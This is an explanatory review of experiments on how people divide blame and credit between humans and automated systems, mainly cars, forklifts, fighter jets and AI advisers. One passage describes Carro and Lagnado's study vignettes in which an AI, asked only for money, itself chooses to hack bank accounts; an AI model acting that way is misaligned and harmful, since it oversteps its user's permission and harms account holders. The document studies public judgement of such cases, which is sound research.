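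People might hold a complacent operator less responsible if they knew how hard it is to supervise automation. Beckers and colleagues didn't explain this to their participants, and 201 of the 250 had rarely or never driven a car with automation. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, held Robyn less responsible. A follow-up could test whether knowledge makes the difference by explaining the research to half of the participants. Robyn also had a steering wheel in front of her throughout, and other experiments discussed below suggest that having a manual override affects blame in its own right.

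### Alerts and cameras

A maker accused of relying on inattentive drivers can reply that its car monitors them and sounds an alert when they stop paying attention. If that works, fewer drivers lapse, and those who ignore the alerts can't say they had no warning. The strength of this reply depends on what the car measures.

The Tesla that the 14 volunteers drove measured force on the steering wheel. IIHS counted 3,858 attention warnings in just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, about one every three miles. Drivers typically responded within three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. About half of the warnings came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, which gave drivers little reason to take them seriously. Over the four weeks, drivers learned to keep warnings from escalating without paying more attention to the road. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of escalated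 warnings fell by 64%, but the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, and around the alerts drivers looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before.

Newer systems use cameras to follow the driver's eyes. The one in Nkusi and colleagues' simulator gave a warning when a driver looked away for more than 5 seconds at once, or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. Nudging the wheel doesn't prevent the warning, so the system is harder to get around. But a driver who keeps her glances short can spend almost a third of her time looking elsewhere without a warning, and at 50 km/h a car travels 69 metres in 5 seconds. Eight drivers in the first group came close to the barrier or hit it despite this system, and the researchers conclude that such monitoring may not be enough for safety in cities.

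Cameras also detect phone use better than daydreaming. A driver thinking about her holiday may be looking straight ahead, and a system that tracks only her eyes will register her as attentive. French researchers quoted by Aerossurance hope that mind wandering can one day be detected from other signs, but they say its exact link to poor takeovers has yet to be demonstrated. Until mind wandering can be detected, a maker can't cite its camera as proof that a daydreaming driver had fair warning.

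Alerts can add to both the driver's blame and the maker's. A driver who nudges the wheel to silence a reminder and goes back to her phone has ignored a warning and defeated a safeguard, so she is more at fault than one whose attention drifted without setting off an alert. But if the maker's data show thousands of drivers doing the same, the maker can no longer assume that a nudge means the driver is paying attention.

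Makers can also keep drivers involved instead of policing them. In Nkusi and colleagues' study, drivers whose car regularly prompted them to take over trusted it less than drivers whose car never did. The researchers conclude that these prompts kept drivers monitoring the car and helped them intervene better when the silent failure came. They ran the two groups as separate studies several months apart, so other differences could have contributed. If the effect is real, a maker that improves its automation until it almost never prompts drivers to take over needs another way to keep them attentive, such as practice in dealing with failures.

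## How people divide blame after a crash

Beckers and colleagues' participants may have held the driver mainly responsible because she was human or because she was the supervisor. Separating these explanations requires swapping the roles so that the machine supervises the human, as Awad and colleagues did in five studies between November 2016 and March 2019. Later experiments support some of their results and seem to contradict others, largely because the researchers asked about different kinds of mistake.

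### When both the driver and the machine fail

Most of the stories are about a man called Hank. In one, he drives round a bend on a mountain road and sees a pedestrian in his lane. His brakes fail. He could swerve into the other lane, which is empty, but decides not to. The car's software can override him, but it "decided to not override", and the car kills the pedestrian. In another story the roles are reversed, so the car drives and Hank can override it. Other versions have two human drivers, two driving programs, or only one driver, either human or software.

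After each story, participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each party was and how much it had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. Study 1 had 786 participants in September 2017, and Study 2 had 779 in May 2017. All were Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The table gives the average ratings when everyone who could have saved the pedestrian failed to. In Study 2, some participants rated the car and others rated the company that made it, and the table combines their ratings into one figure for the machine.

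| Who drives | Who can override | Hank, Study 1 | Machine, Study 1 | Hank, Study 2 | Machine, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hank | Machine | 77.7 | 53.4 | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine | Hank | 72.7 | 57.2 | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine | Nobody | – | – | 32.6 | 75.6 |
| Hank | Nobody | – | – | 75.7 | 36.3 |

People blamed the machine much less when a human shared control. In Study 2, its blame rating was 75.6 in a fully automated car, 59.5 when a human supervised it, and 48.5 when it was only the human's backup. In all three cases, the machine let the car hit a man it could have avoided. Sharing control barely lowered the rating of Hank, the human driver, which was 75.7 when he drove alone and 72.8 when the software could have corrected his mistake.

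The total blame people assign can rise when more parties are at fault. In Study 1, two human drivers who both failed received blame ratings of about 74 each, nearly as much as Hank received for failing alone. Two programs received about 68 each, but a program's rating was 11 to 15 points lower when its partner was Hank. Each failure was necessary for the death, so each party has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Participants' ratings of the human roughly matched this measure, but they treated the machine's failure as less important when a human had also failed.

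Participants probably blamed the car's maker partly for the failed brakes. In an ordinary car with no driving software, the car or its maker received a blame rating of 36.3 in this story and 17.6 in one where the brakes worked. Blame for the brakes should have raised the machine's rating, so it can't explain why the machine was blamed less than Hank.

A more serious problem is that Hank sees the pedestrian and decides not to swerve. In real missed interventions, the driver has usually noticed the danger too late or not at all. A man who chooses not to swerve seems callous, whereas software that does the same seems broken. The stories may exaggerate how much more people blame a human than software when the human was merely slow or inattentive.

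The researchers published the final version in 2020 as *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, with Awad and Levine as joint first authors. They leave open why people blame the machine less. Participants rated the person and the machine as about equally competent, so low expectations of the machine are probably not the reason. People may be unsure whether a machine can be at fault at all.

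### How big the difference is

The difference in blame between human and machine varied widely across the five studies. The last column of the table shows how many more points of blame the human received than the machine when both failed, according to the published regressions.

| Study | Date | Participants | Story | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | November 2016 | 973 | Killing five people instead of one | 3.6 |
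| 2 | May 2017 | 779 | Avoidable death | 17.5 |
| 1 | September 2017 | 786 | Avoidable death | 16.9 |
| 4 | January 2019 | 375 | Avoidable death, told as a news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | March 2019 | 2,000 | Same as Study 4 | 2.6 |

Study 3 is a special case because the driver must either stay in lane and kill five people or swerve and kill one. It isn't obvious that staying in lane is a mistake, and the ratings were low for everyone, around 35 to 42 out of 100. In the 2018 version of the paper, Awad and colleagues reported no difference between human and machine in these dilemmas. The difference of 3.6 points comes from the published analysis, which left out participants who had rated the car's programmer.

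Study 5 deserves the most weight because the polling company YouGov ran it with a sample chosen to represent the US population. The difference was only 2.6 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. That is statistically detectable, but less than a sixth of the difference in Study 1. The regression implies average ratings of about 69 for the human and 67 for the machine.

Participants in Studies 4 and 5 read the same articles two months apart, so the fall from 10.7 to 2.6 probably reflects who took part. In Studies 1 and 2, the median age was 32 or 33 and more than half of the participants had a degree. In Study 5, the median age was 49 and 30% had a degree. The earlier fall, from about 17 to 10.7, is harder to explain. The news format was new, participants rated blame but not causation, and the fatal Uber crash had happened in March 2018.

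The driver's blame rating barely changed across these studies, at about 72 in Study 2, 72 in Study 4 and 69 in Study 5, while the machine's rose from 54 to 61 to 67. The gap narrowed mainly because people blamed the machine more. Older and more typical Americans blamed the driver about as much as the online workers did, but they blamed the machine almost as much as the driver.

The direction of the result is fairly robust. In Study 5, 33 of the 40 demographic groups examined blamed the human more, and most of the exceptions were small groups. But the claim that the public puts little blame on machines relies on the online samples, and the representative sample supports only a much weaker claim.

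### When the machine overrides a correct driver

In the stories about wrong interventions, Hank correctly stays in his lane, but the software swerves into a man in the other lane. Participants in Study 1 rated the software's blame at 83.9 and Hank's at 19.3. When the car drove correctly and Hank overrode it, they rated his blame at 86.9 and the car's at 16.2. Study 2's results were much the same.

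In Study 1, making the mistake added about 64 points to a party's rating. Being human added only about 2, a difference the researchers did not treat as reliable after correcting for the number of tests. When only one party errs, people blame that party, and it matters little whether it is a human or a machine.

These ratings are relevant to the maker's fear that the public will punish a wrong intervention more than a missed one. When a machine backed up a human driver, people rated the machine's blame at 53.4 for a missed intervention and 83.9 for a wrong one in Study 1, and at 48.5 and 78.2 in Study 2. Someone died in every story, so the harm was equal, but people blamed the machine about 1.6 times as much for the wrong intervention.

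The fear is therefore reasonable, but the difference is smaller than the factor of five used in the earlier example. If the maker's costs rose in the same proportion as these ratings, its threshold for braking would rise from 1% to about 1.6%, rather than to 4.8%. This is only a rough guide, because blame ratings don't measure the maker's costs, and a lawsuit or news coverage could magnify the difference. The stories also leave out the most common wrong intervention on the road, a needless stop that startles the driver but hurts nobody.

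Awad and colleagues think that crashes caused by wrong interventions could provoke a public overreaction and delay the adoption of automated cars. They also worry that a driver who expects people to blame the machine for a wrong intervention might not try to correct it, because a failed correction could make the crash look like his own fault. Nobody has shown that drivers behave this way, and a driver whose car is swerving towards a pedestrian is unlikely to be thinking about how a jury would assign blame.

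### When the machine hands over before the crash

In Awad and colleagues' stories, each party has a separate chance to act. Real automation often hands the task over instead, sometimes with only seconds to spare. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (2021), the legal scholar Joseph Avery tested how people judge such cases. He gave 30 Americans eligible for jury service sixteen short reports of crashes in which an automated car had instructed its driver to take over.

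The reports differed in how much recent practice the driver had, how hard the situation was, and how long after the handover the crash happened. Participants marked a scale from 0, "definitely the human driver", to 100, "definitely the AI", with 50 for equal fault. The average rating was 12.5, and no report averaged above 28. Participants blamed the driver heavily even when she had just been given control in a hard situation after a long time without driving.

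Avery then changed the machine's end of the scale. When it referred to the AI's developers, another 30 people gave an average of 12.5, and when it referred to the company that created the AI, another 30 gave an average of 15.4. A further 35 people answered questions about blame, legal liability and several kinds of cause, including proximate cause, the legal term for a cause closely enough connected to the harm to support liability. The answers to seven such questions were nearly the same, and all pointed to the driver.

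Avery calls this tendency "fumble bias". The name implies that people are wrong to blame the driver so much, which is clearer for some of the reports than for others. In some, the driver had been at the wheel for at least half an hour before the crash. By then she was simply driving, so holding her responsible isn't a bias. It is more troubling that people blame her so much when she had only moments to react.

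The car experiments also had no comparison with a handover between two people. Avery included one in a second experiment, with 130 participants, about a judge who sets bail after receiving a recommendation. The defendant goes to jail because he can't pay, and researchers later suspect racial bias. On the same kind of scale, the average was 37.6 when the recommendation came from an AI, meaning participants held the judge more at fault, and 46.8, close to equal fault, when it came from a human expert.

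People blamed the judge about 9 points more for following a machine than for following a person. This is good evidence that the type of adviser matters, but the effect is far smaller than one would expect from the lopsided ratings for the car crashes. Much of the blame in those cases probably comes from the driver being the last one in control.

Avery proposes that people look for a party capable of moral judgement. On a scale of 0 to 100 for moral capacity, participants gave the judge 63, the human expert 50 and the AI 18. They also assigned more fault to parties with higher scores, although the association was weak. Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone" includes the suggestion that people blame operators to protect the system's reputation. Avery considers this less plausible because ordinary participants had no stake in the reputation of a car or an algorithm.

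### A manual mode that nobody used

In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found that people can blame a human who never took over the car because she could in principle have driven it herself. People blamed her even when she would not have had the time or ability to prevent the crash.

In one experiment, 136 Norwegians read about someone who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than a human driver, but it accidentally swerves into traffic and badly hurts people in both cars. Half of the participants read that the car could only drive itself, and the other half read that it also had a manual mode but the owner had chosen to let it drive. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), a summary of the research, reports that participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They were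 angrier with the owner and thought criticism and punishment were more deserved.

The manual mode also led participants to rate the maker as less liable, though still more liable than the owner. The results were the same among people who owned cars with some self-driving ability, such as Teslas. The researchers found similar effects in stories about a surgical robot that cuts an artery, software that misses a tumour on an X-ray, and an automated investor that bankrupts a widow.

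The last experiment, with 454 Americans, examined why. In the story, a self-driving car mistakenly injures a child. When the car had a manual mode, participants were more inclined to see the owner as a cause of the accident and to imagine that it would not have happened if the owner had driven. Both thoughts were associated with more blame. The effect also occurred when participants read that the car made fewer mistakes than human drivers.

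That last result is hard to justify. If the car is safer than its owner, letting it drive was the better choice, and on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure the owner added no risk. A participant who replied that the owner could have done better at that moment would be judging the choice by its outcome, since the owner had to choose a mode before knowing what would happen. The case is different if the owner had reason to distrust the automation, for example in heavy snow.

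Arnestad and colleagues also found that people want a manual mode anyway. Dinerstein describes an experiment in which 97 Americans chose between two cars that were identical except that one had a manual override and cost 10% more. Most preferred the override, although they had read that the car drove better than they would. A maker can therefore sell an option that customers value and reduce its own share of the blame, even if the option adds no safety because nobody can use it in time.

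The results fit Study 2 of Awad and colleagues, in which giving Hank an override raised his rating from 32.6 to 70.2. But Hank had a real chance to use it and didn't, which is a much better reason to blame him. His rating of 32.6 when he had no control over the car is also surprisingly high. According to a later review, *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) found that people hold the occupants of fully automated cars responsible partly because they expect them to foresee that the car might cause harm.

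Nearly the same distinction appears in medicine. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two experiments with 780 participants in total. In the scenario, an AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants blamed the nurse about equally whether she had to approve each decision or only had to step in when necessary, but far less when she had no part in the decision. The system does not act physically, but a nurse who steps in when necessary resembles the person with a stop button. Blame seems to depend on whether she could intervene at all, and hardly on how often her job required it.

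### Experiments that blame the machine more, or equally

Other researchers have found that people judge automation more harshly than humans. In a *Risk Analysis* article on blame attribution asymmetry, Peng Liu and Yong Du (2021) compared crashes caused by the automation in a partly automated car with equivalent crashes caused by its driver. People blamed the automation and its creators more than the driver. Franklin and colleagues (2021) found the same tendency when they compared self-driving cars with human drivers who made mistakes alone.

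These results don't directly contradict those of Awad and colleagues. Liu and Du compared two crashes, each with one culprit. Awad and colleagues found that participants favored the machine most when both parties had failed and had to be judged side by side. Someone can think a machine's mistake is worse than a person's when it is the only mistake, and still blame the person more when both are at fault. The results conflict more for wrong interventions, where only one party errs and Awad and colleagues found hardly any difference between blame for the machine and blame for the person.

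Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no general preference for blaming the human or the machine. In three studies with 628 participants, they gave participants stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever party had violated a norm, and the violation had about the same effect on blame for the human as for the machine. In the third study, more blame for one party went with less for the other, whichever was human.

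In Hank's car, one party always has the job of correcting the other, and a human who can override a machine has authority over it. Meier and colleagues removed that relationship by having the human and the machine act independently. Their results suggest that people don't automatically excuse machines, and that machines in the shared cars get less blame at least partly because the human is the driver or supervisor.

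Two papers from 2026 examine the human's position more closely, but neither is about a physical system. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people about a bank's lending team that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. The stories didn't indicate which member of the team was at fault. Across four studies with about 1,800 participants, people assigned the human employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person.

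The effect held even when participants imagined themselves as the employee and could have blamed the AI instead. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it to autonomy. Participants saw the AI as working within limits that other people had set, and so saw the human as having a real choice. The effect was almost as strong for a filing error as for a serious breach, so the severity of the harm doesn't seem to explain it.

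Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used stories in which an AI makes money for its user by hacking into bank accounts, and varied whether the user or the AI chose the method and the goal. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the method, the AI's blame rose to 73.7 and the user's fell to 49.7. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made hardly any further difference.

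Autonomy explains only part of this. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, and participants consistently saw a human as more of a cause than an AI that gave the same instruction or carried out the same hacking. So people seem to hold the human somewhat more responsible even when both have equal freedom. A hacking program that can choose which crime to commit is also very different from a forklift radar, which controls only whether to brake.

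### Why the results differ

The table compares the main experiments by what went wrong and what the human could do about it.

| Experiment | What went wrong | The human's position | Who received more blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, missed interventions | Both failed | Drove or could override | The human, by 3 to 17 points |
| Awad and colleagues, wrong interventions | One overrode the other | Drove or could override | Whoever erred |
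| Avery, car crashes | Crash after a handover | Had just taken over, or had done so earlier | The human |
| Arnestad and colleagues | The machine erred | Could or could not have driven | The maker, but less so with a manual mode |
| Liu and Du | Either the human or the automation erred | Shared control | The automation |
| Meier and colleagues | One or both violated a norm | Acted independently | Whoever violated a norm |
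| Nyilasy and colleagues | Unclear who erred | Worked in a team with an AI | The human, compared with a human team |

When one party is clearly at fault, people mostly blame that party. Whether it is a human or a machine makes a small difference, and in several studies people blame the machine more. When both have erred, or nobody knows which did, many people base their judgment on the human's authority over the machine. Most accidents with supervised automation are of this second kind, because one party made a mistake and the other failed to intervene.

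People seem to blame each party according to how far they think it was obliged and able to prevent the mistake. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, which studied wrong classifications by an AI, not vehicles. A human with an override seems both obliged and able to prevent a crash, but may be unable to do so in time. Participants in the manual-mode experiments blamed owners who could not have acted in time, and Beckers and colleagues' participants did not excuse a driver whom they rated as less able to react.

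How people divide blame can also depend on which party represents the machine. In Avery's experiment, it made little difference whether the alternative to the driver was the AI, its developers or the company. But when Carro and Lagnado added a developer to their story, participants saw the developer as a strong cause and assigned less causal responsibility to the user but no less to the AI. An experiment that leaves out the people behind the machine may therefore overstate how much responsibility people would give the operator in a real case.

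Differences in how questions are worded can also make studies appear to contradict each other. In the manual-mode experiments, participants rated the maker as more liable than the owner, while Avery's participants held the driver more at fault than the company. A person can consistently think that the driver behaved badly and that the company should pay. Avery's participants gave the same answers for liability as for fault, but they rated the driver against the company on a single scale, and their driver had taken control before the crash.

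A single scale also does not show how much blame people assign in total. A mark of 25 could mean that people barely blamed the machine, or that they blamed it heavily and the driver even more. Awad and colleagues had participants rate each party separately, and in Study 5 both received more than 65 out of 100. This suggests that the public would not tolerate a faulty machine.

All of these experiments are about harmful outcomes. The pattern may change when the outcome is good, since PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools* (2023) reports that people held AI driving assistants more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones.

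### From ratings to verdicts

Awad and colleagues expect juries to be biased towards absolving carmakers when both driver and machine have failed, which would leave carmakers with too little reason to improve their cars. They compare this to the years before the 1960s, when people blamed drivers for crashes, and carmakers had little liability for injuries to occupants. They argue that regulation was needed to make carmakers design cars that protect people in a crash.

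Study 5's representative sample weakens this prediction. Juries are drawn from the general public, so Study 5 is a better guide to them than the studies of online workers. If jurors divided damages in proportion to the ratings, which they need not do, the maker of a machine that backed up a human driver would pay about 40% based on Study 2. Based on the average ratings in Study 5, it would pay about 49%, nearly an equal split.

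Jurors also learn far more than a participant who reads a few sentences. They may see the driver's phone records, the maker's internal tests and the victim's family. Awad and Levine point out that emotional details can skew people's judgements, and that news reports and community leaders shape what the public thinks of a crash. In defence of their method, they note that research that finds large differences between hypothetical and real cases mostly concerns what people would do themselves, whereas their participants only judged others.

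Jurors also deliberate, whereas participants in these experiments could not discuss the case. Research on group discussion is inconsistent, but Avery notes good evidence that it can push groups towards more extreme positions. If most jurors start out blaming the driver, they might blame her more after deliberating. But one juror who understands automation could correct the rest.

Avery tested whether such knowledge helps. He gave the bail story to 80 new participants, half of whom also read a summary of research on how handovers from machines put people at a disadvantage. Those who didn't read the summary averaged 38.3, again holding the judge more at fault, while those who read it averaged 49.4, almost exactly equal fault.

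This is close to the follow-up that Beckers and colleagues' study needs, but Avery ran it only with the judge, not a driver. The summary was also one-sided, because it stated clearly that handovers set the human up to fail. In a trial, the maker could call its own expert to point out that most drivers respond to a warning. The educated group's answers also varied more, and Avery suggests that some people may have blamed the judge more after learning that humans do badly in this role.

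### Whether experience changes the pattern

Awad and colleagues collected their last data in March 2019, when few people had ridden in a self-driving car. They wondered whether the difference in blame between humans and machines would disappear as machines became familiar. The newer experiments use other stories and arrangements, so none repeats the 2019 survey closely enough to measure a change. The best evidence on experience is still that owners of partly automated cars responded to a manual mode just as other people did, which suggests that familiarity alone doesn't remove the effect.

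In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) report a November 2026 survey of 34 fire station staff in Himeji, Japan, who might have to work with self-driving ambulances. The crew would not have to touch the wheel or pedals, but 21 of the 34 named the crew as mainly responsible for a crash in ordinary driving. Eight named the system or its maker, and five named the fire department.

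The answers hardly changed for emergency driving, although respondents trusted the ambulance less then. Those who named the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility on average. Almost all had used driver assistance, but only one had ridden in a robotaxi. The researchers asked about operational responsibility, not legal liability, so the answers may reflect professional duty more than blame. A paramedic treating a patient in the back can hardly watch the road too. One respondent would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash that happened while it was on.

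## Credit when the machine prevents a mistake

Credit for a successful intervention depends on what would have happened without it. Investigators can't observe that, so they have to estimate it, either for a single rescue or for the accident rate of a whole fleet.

### A pilot who lost consciousness

Many US Air Force F-16 fighters carry a system called Auto GCAS, which flies the aircraft away from the ground when it is about to crash. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes one rescue. A student pilot turned so hard that he lost consciousness, and his jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor, Luke O'Sullivan, could only watch. With less than four seconds left, the jet rolled upright and climbed away. O'Sullivan couldn't tell whether the system had done this or the student had woken up. He found out after the flight from the recording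 of the student's head-up display.

Evidence for a single rescue is rarely stronger than this. The jet was heading for the ground and its pilot was unconscious. Without the machine, he would have survived only if he had woken and recovered within four seconds, which O'Sullivan thought impossible.

The evidence is clear partly because the system acts late. It compares the jet's predicted path with a map of the terrain, prompts the pilot to pull up, and takes over only if the pilot does nothing. Its design rules rank avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. A machine that acts on weaker evidence leaves more doubt about whether each intervention was needed. On the normal setting described earlier, the forklift's radar stops the truck 109 times a year, nine times for a colleague and 100 times needlessly. A manager who counted every stop as a rescue would credit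 the radar with about 12 times its actual number of rescues.

The Air Force and the aircraft's maker keep a running total of rescues. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves since late 2014, involving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, presumably because it is older. These totals depend on the judgement that each pilot would otherwise have died. The Air Force used past accident rates to forecast that the system would save ten lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. The total for lives already exceeds that forecast. Either the forecast was cautious, or a few of those pilots would have recovered by themselves.

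Some of the credit belongs to people who were not involved in the flight. Engineers had the system working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. In 2003 it asked Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, to review the decision. According to Shapiro, the accident data he received did not compare deaths with hours flown. Mapes added the flying hours and found that most deaths in fighters came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated, not from combat or mechanical failure. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. If Mapes's argument revived the programme, he deserves part of the credit for saving the student's life.

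### Crashes that nobody can point to

A driver whose car brakes in time usually drives on, and no investigator reviews a recording. Researchers therefore count the crashes that still happen and compare cars with and without the system. The largest count comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data. Its 2025 paper, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023, so the systems seem to be improving.

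PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found a larger reduction, of 55.3%, in crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries. It mainly used quasi-induced exposure, a method that doesn't require knowing how far each car drove. Analysts compare crashes that the system could prevent with control crashes that it could not. A common control is being hit from behind, since a car's own brakes can't stop the car behind it.

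Suppose cars without emergency braking hit the car ahead 100 times for every 100 times that another driver hits them from behind. If cars with the system do so only 51 times, the estimated reduction is 49%. More generally, if cars with the system still have N such crashes and the reduction is E, then

crashes prevented = N × E / (1 − E)

With E at 0.49, about 96 crashes did not happen for every 100 that did. Nobody can name a single driver among those 96.

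The estimate is also a net figure, so any crashes the system causes by making drivers careless have already lowered it. But needless braking could inflate the estimate. If it leads other drivers to hit these cars from behind 5% more often, control crashes rise from 100 to 105, and an estimated reduction of 49% would correspond to a true reduction of about 46%.

It is also unclear how much credit belongs to the brakes. Every car in the PARTS data with emergency braking also had a forward collision warning, so some drivers presumably heard the warning and stopped the car themselves. The data record whether a car left the factory with the system, but not whether the system was on or acted. If some drivers had switched it off, the average understates how many crashes it prevents when it is on.

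The record is much weaker for people outside cars. PARTS found 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, far below the 25 to 27% reduction that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated for pedestrians. For crashes with fatal or serious injuries, PARTS estimated a 10% reduction, but it had too few cases to be confident that there was any.

An average, whether high or low, doesn't show whether a particular stop was a rescue. The rescued student can thank particular people for his life. A driver can't learn from the PARTS figures whether she owes anyone thanks, but the figures do support giving credit to the manufacturers that fitted the brakes and the regulators who pressed for them.

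### An AI that warns the driver

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found that people hold AI assistants more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk and kept 746 of them for the main study. Each read one short story about Alex, who is driving in thick fog towards a stop sign while another car approaches with priority. An AI assistant warns him, either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Alex follows the advice and brakes. In some versions he avoids the other car, and in others he crashes into it anyway.

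Participants then used a slider from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree) to rate statements such as "Alex was responsible for the accident" or "the assistant was responsible for avoiding it". Some participants read versions in which the assistant was "inactive". In the full stories, reprinted in Longin (2023), *The Social Role of AI Advisers*, an electrical fault had made the assistant unavailable for that drive. Alex knew this, and he braked on instinct. The table shows how the average ratings of responsibility changed.

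| Comparison | AI assistant | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Crash: active assistant instead of inactive | 47 points higher | 28 points lower |
| Crash avoided: active assistant instead of inactive | 137 points higher | 43 points lower |
| Active assistant: crash avoided instead of crash | 86 points higher | No reliable change |
| Inactive assistant: crash avoided instead of crash | No reliable change | 18 points higher |

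Participants rated the active assistant 68 points below the driver after a crash and 14 points above him after an avoided crash. The researchers' regression, however, treated the assistant and driver as equal when the crash was avoided. Ratings of blame, praise and causation followed the same pattern, and it made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. Participants nonetheless agreed strongly that the assistant was just a tool.

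Longin and colleagues offer several explanations for the 86 points. Earlier research found that people give human advisers more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones. Participants may also have doubted that an AI can intend anything, which could matter more for blame than for praise. Longin suggested to PsyPost that people relax their standards when nobody gets hurt, and so find it easier to credit a machine than to blame one.

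A simpler explanation involves no bias. In the crash story, the assistant detected the danger and gave good advice, and Alex took it. He would presumably have crashed without the warning too, so the warning didn't cause the crash. In the other story, the warning may well have been the reason he stopped in time. A careful judge who asked only what difference the assistant made would also give it much more responsibility for the avoided crash. Alex's rating is then the surprising one, since his braking also made a difference only when it worked. Participants may have held him responsible either way because stopping at the sign was his job.

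So the study doesn't test a missed intervention, because no participant read about an assistant that should have warned Alex but didn't. A broken assistant that the driver knows is off is like the forklift radar with an "out of order" tag, which nobody expects to act. These results therefore don't show that people are lenient toward a protective system that fails.

In a follow-up with 194 participants, Longin and colleagues replaced the AI assistant with fog lights, which contained no AI and let Alex see the outline of the other car. They found that whether the lights worked made no reliable difference to anyone's rating, and concluded that people share responsibility with a machine only when AI is involved. But fog lights don't detect a danger or advise anyone to brake, so the AI label was not the only thing that changed. The driver's rating still differed by 17 points depending on whether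 the lights worked, not very far from the 28 points in the main study. An ordinary radar alarm that gives the same warning as the AI would be a fairer comparison. The follow-up also included only crashes, so it can't show whether people would credit the lights for a rescue.

### Less blame when the harm happens

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) found a stranger effect of outcomes on blame. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Then either a dry season left many people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Participants rated Jarvis's blame from 1 to 7.

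Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when no one was harmed. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, because people usually blame humans more when outcomes are worse. After harm, participants also blamed the robot less than the human or the company. The researchers suspect that people look for a human who is really responsible when the harm is serious, but see no need to when no harm was done. They warn that a robot that learned from such feedback could learn to choose actions that risk more harm.

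The evidence for the effect is thin. The difference between the harmful robot and the lucky one was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). There is better evidence that outcomes affect blame for robots differently from blame for humans and companies, although that effect was also small.

Longin and colleagues link their result to Stuart and Kneer's, but the two studies measured different things. Stuart and Kneer asked how much people blamed a robot for doing something risky, both when harm followed and when it didn't. Longin and colleagues compared responsibility for a crash with responsibility for preventing one, and their assistant did nothing wrong in either story. A test of the inverse outcome effect for a protective system would compare a radar that fails to detect a colleague who is then hit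 with one that fails to detect a colleague who happens to step aside. If the effect holds, people would blame the radar more when the colleague steps aside.

### Whether a rescue makes the operator less to blame

Suppose two forklift operators each reverse without looking as a colleague walks behind the truck. Both trucks have the same radar, which stops one truck but fails to react on the other, and the second operator breaks her colleague's leg. Philosophers call this moral luck, a term Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced in the 1970s for cases in which people's moral standing seems to depend on things they don't control.

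The case for blaming both operators equally is based on what they could control. They did the same thing, knew the same facts and took the same risk. The rescued operator did nothing to bring about her rescue, so it is hard to see why the rescue should count in her favour.

People often treat an injury as evidence of how careless someone was, which may partly explain why they blame unlucky people more. A driver who hits someone has, on average, probably paid less attention than one who doesn't. But a protective system can remove that excuse for treating people differently. If the records show that both operators reversed at the same speed without looking, the employer learns nothing more about either of them from the injury.

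Nagel saw that if we discount everything that depends on luck, we may have nothing left to judge. If the radar's reaction shouldn't affect blame, then perhaps it also shouldn't matter whether someone was in the aisle, since the operators didn't control that either. They also didn't choose the temperament that makes them impatient.

Williams observed that a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own feels a regret that no bystander feels, and that we would think less of him if he shrugged it off. The operator who broke her colleague's leg owes him an apology and perhaps help while he recovers. The operator whose machine prevented her mistake may owe her own colleague an apology for the danger, but she has no injury to answer for.

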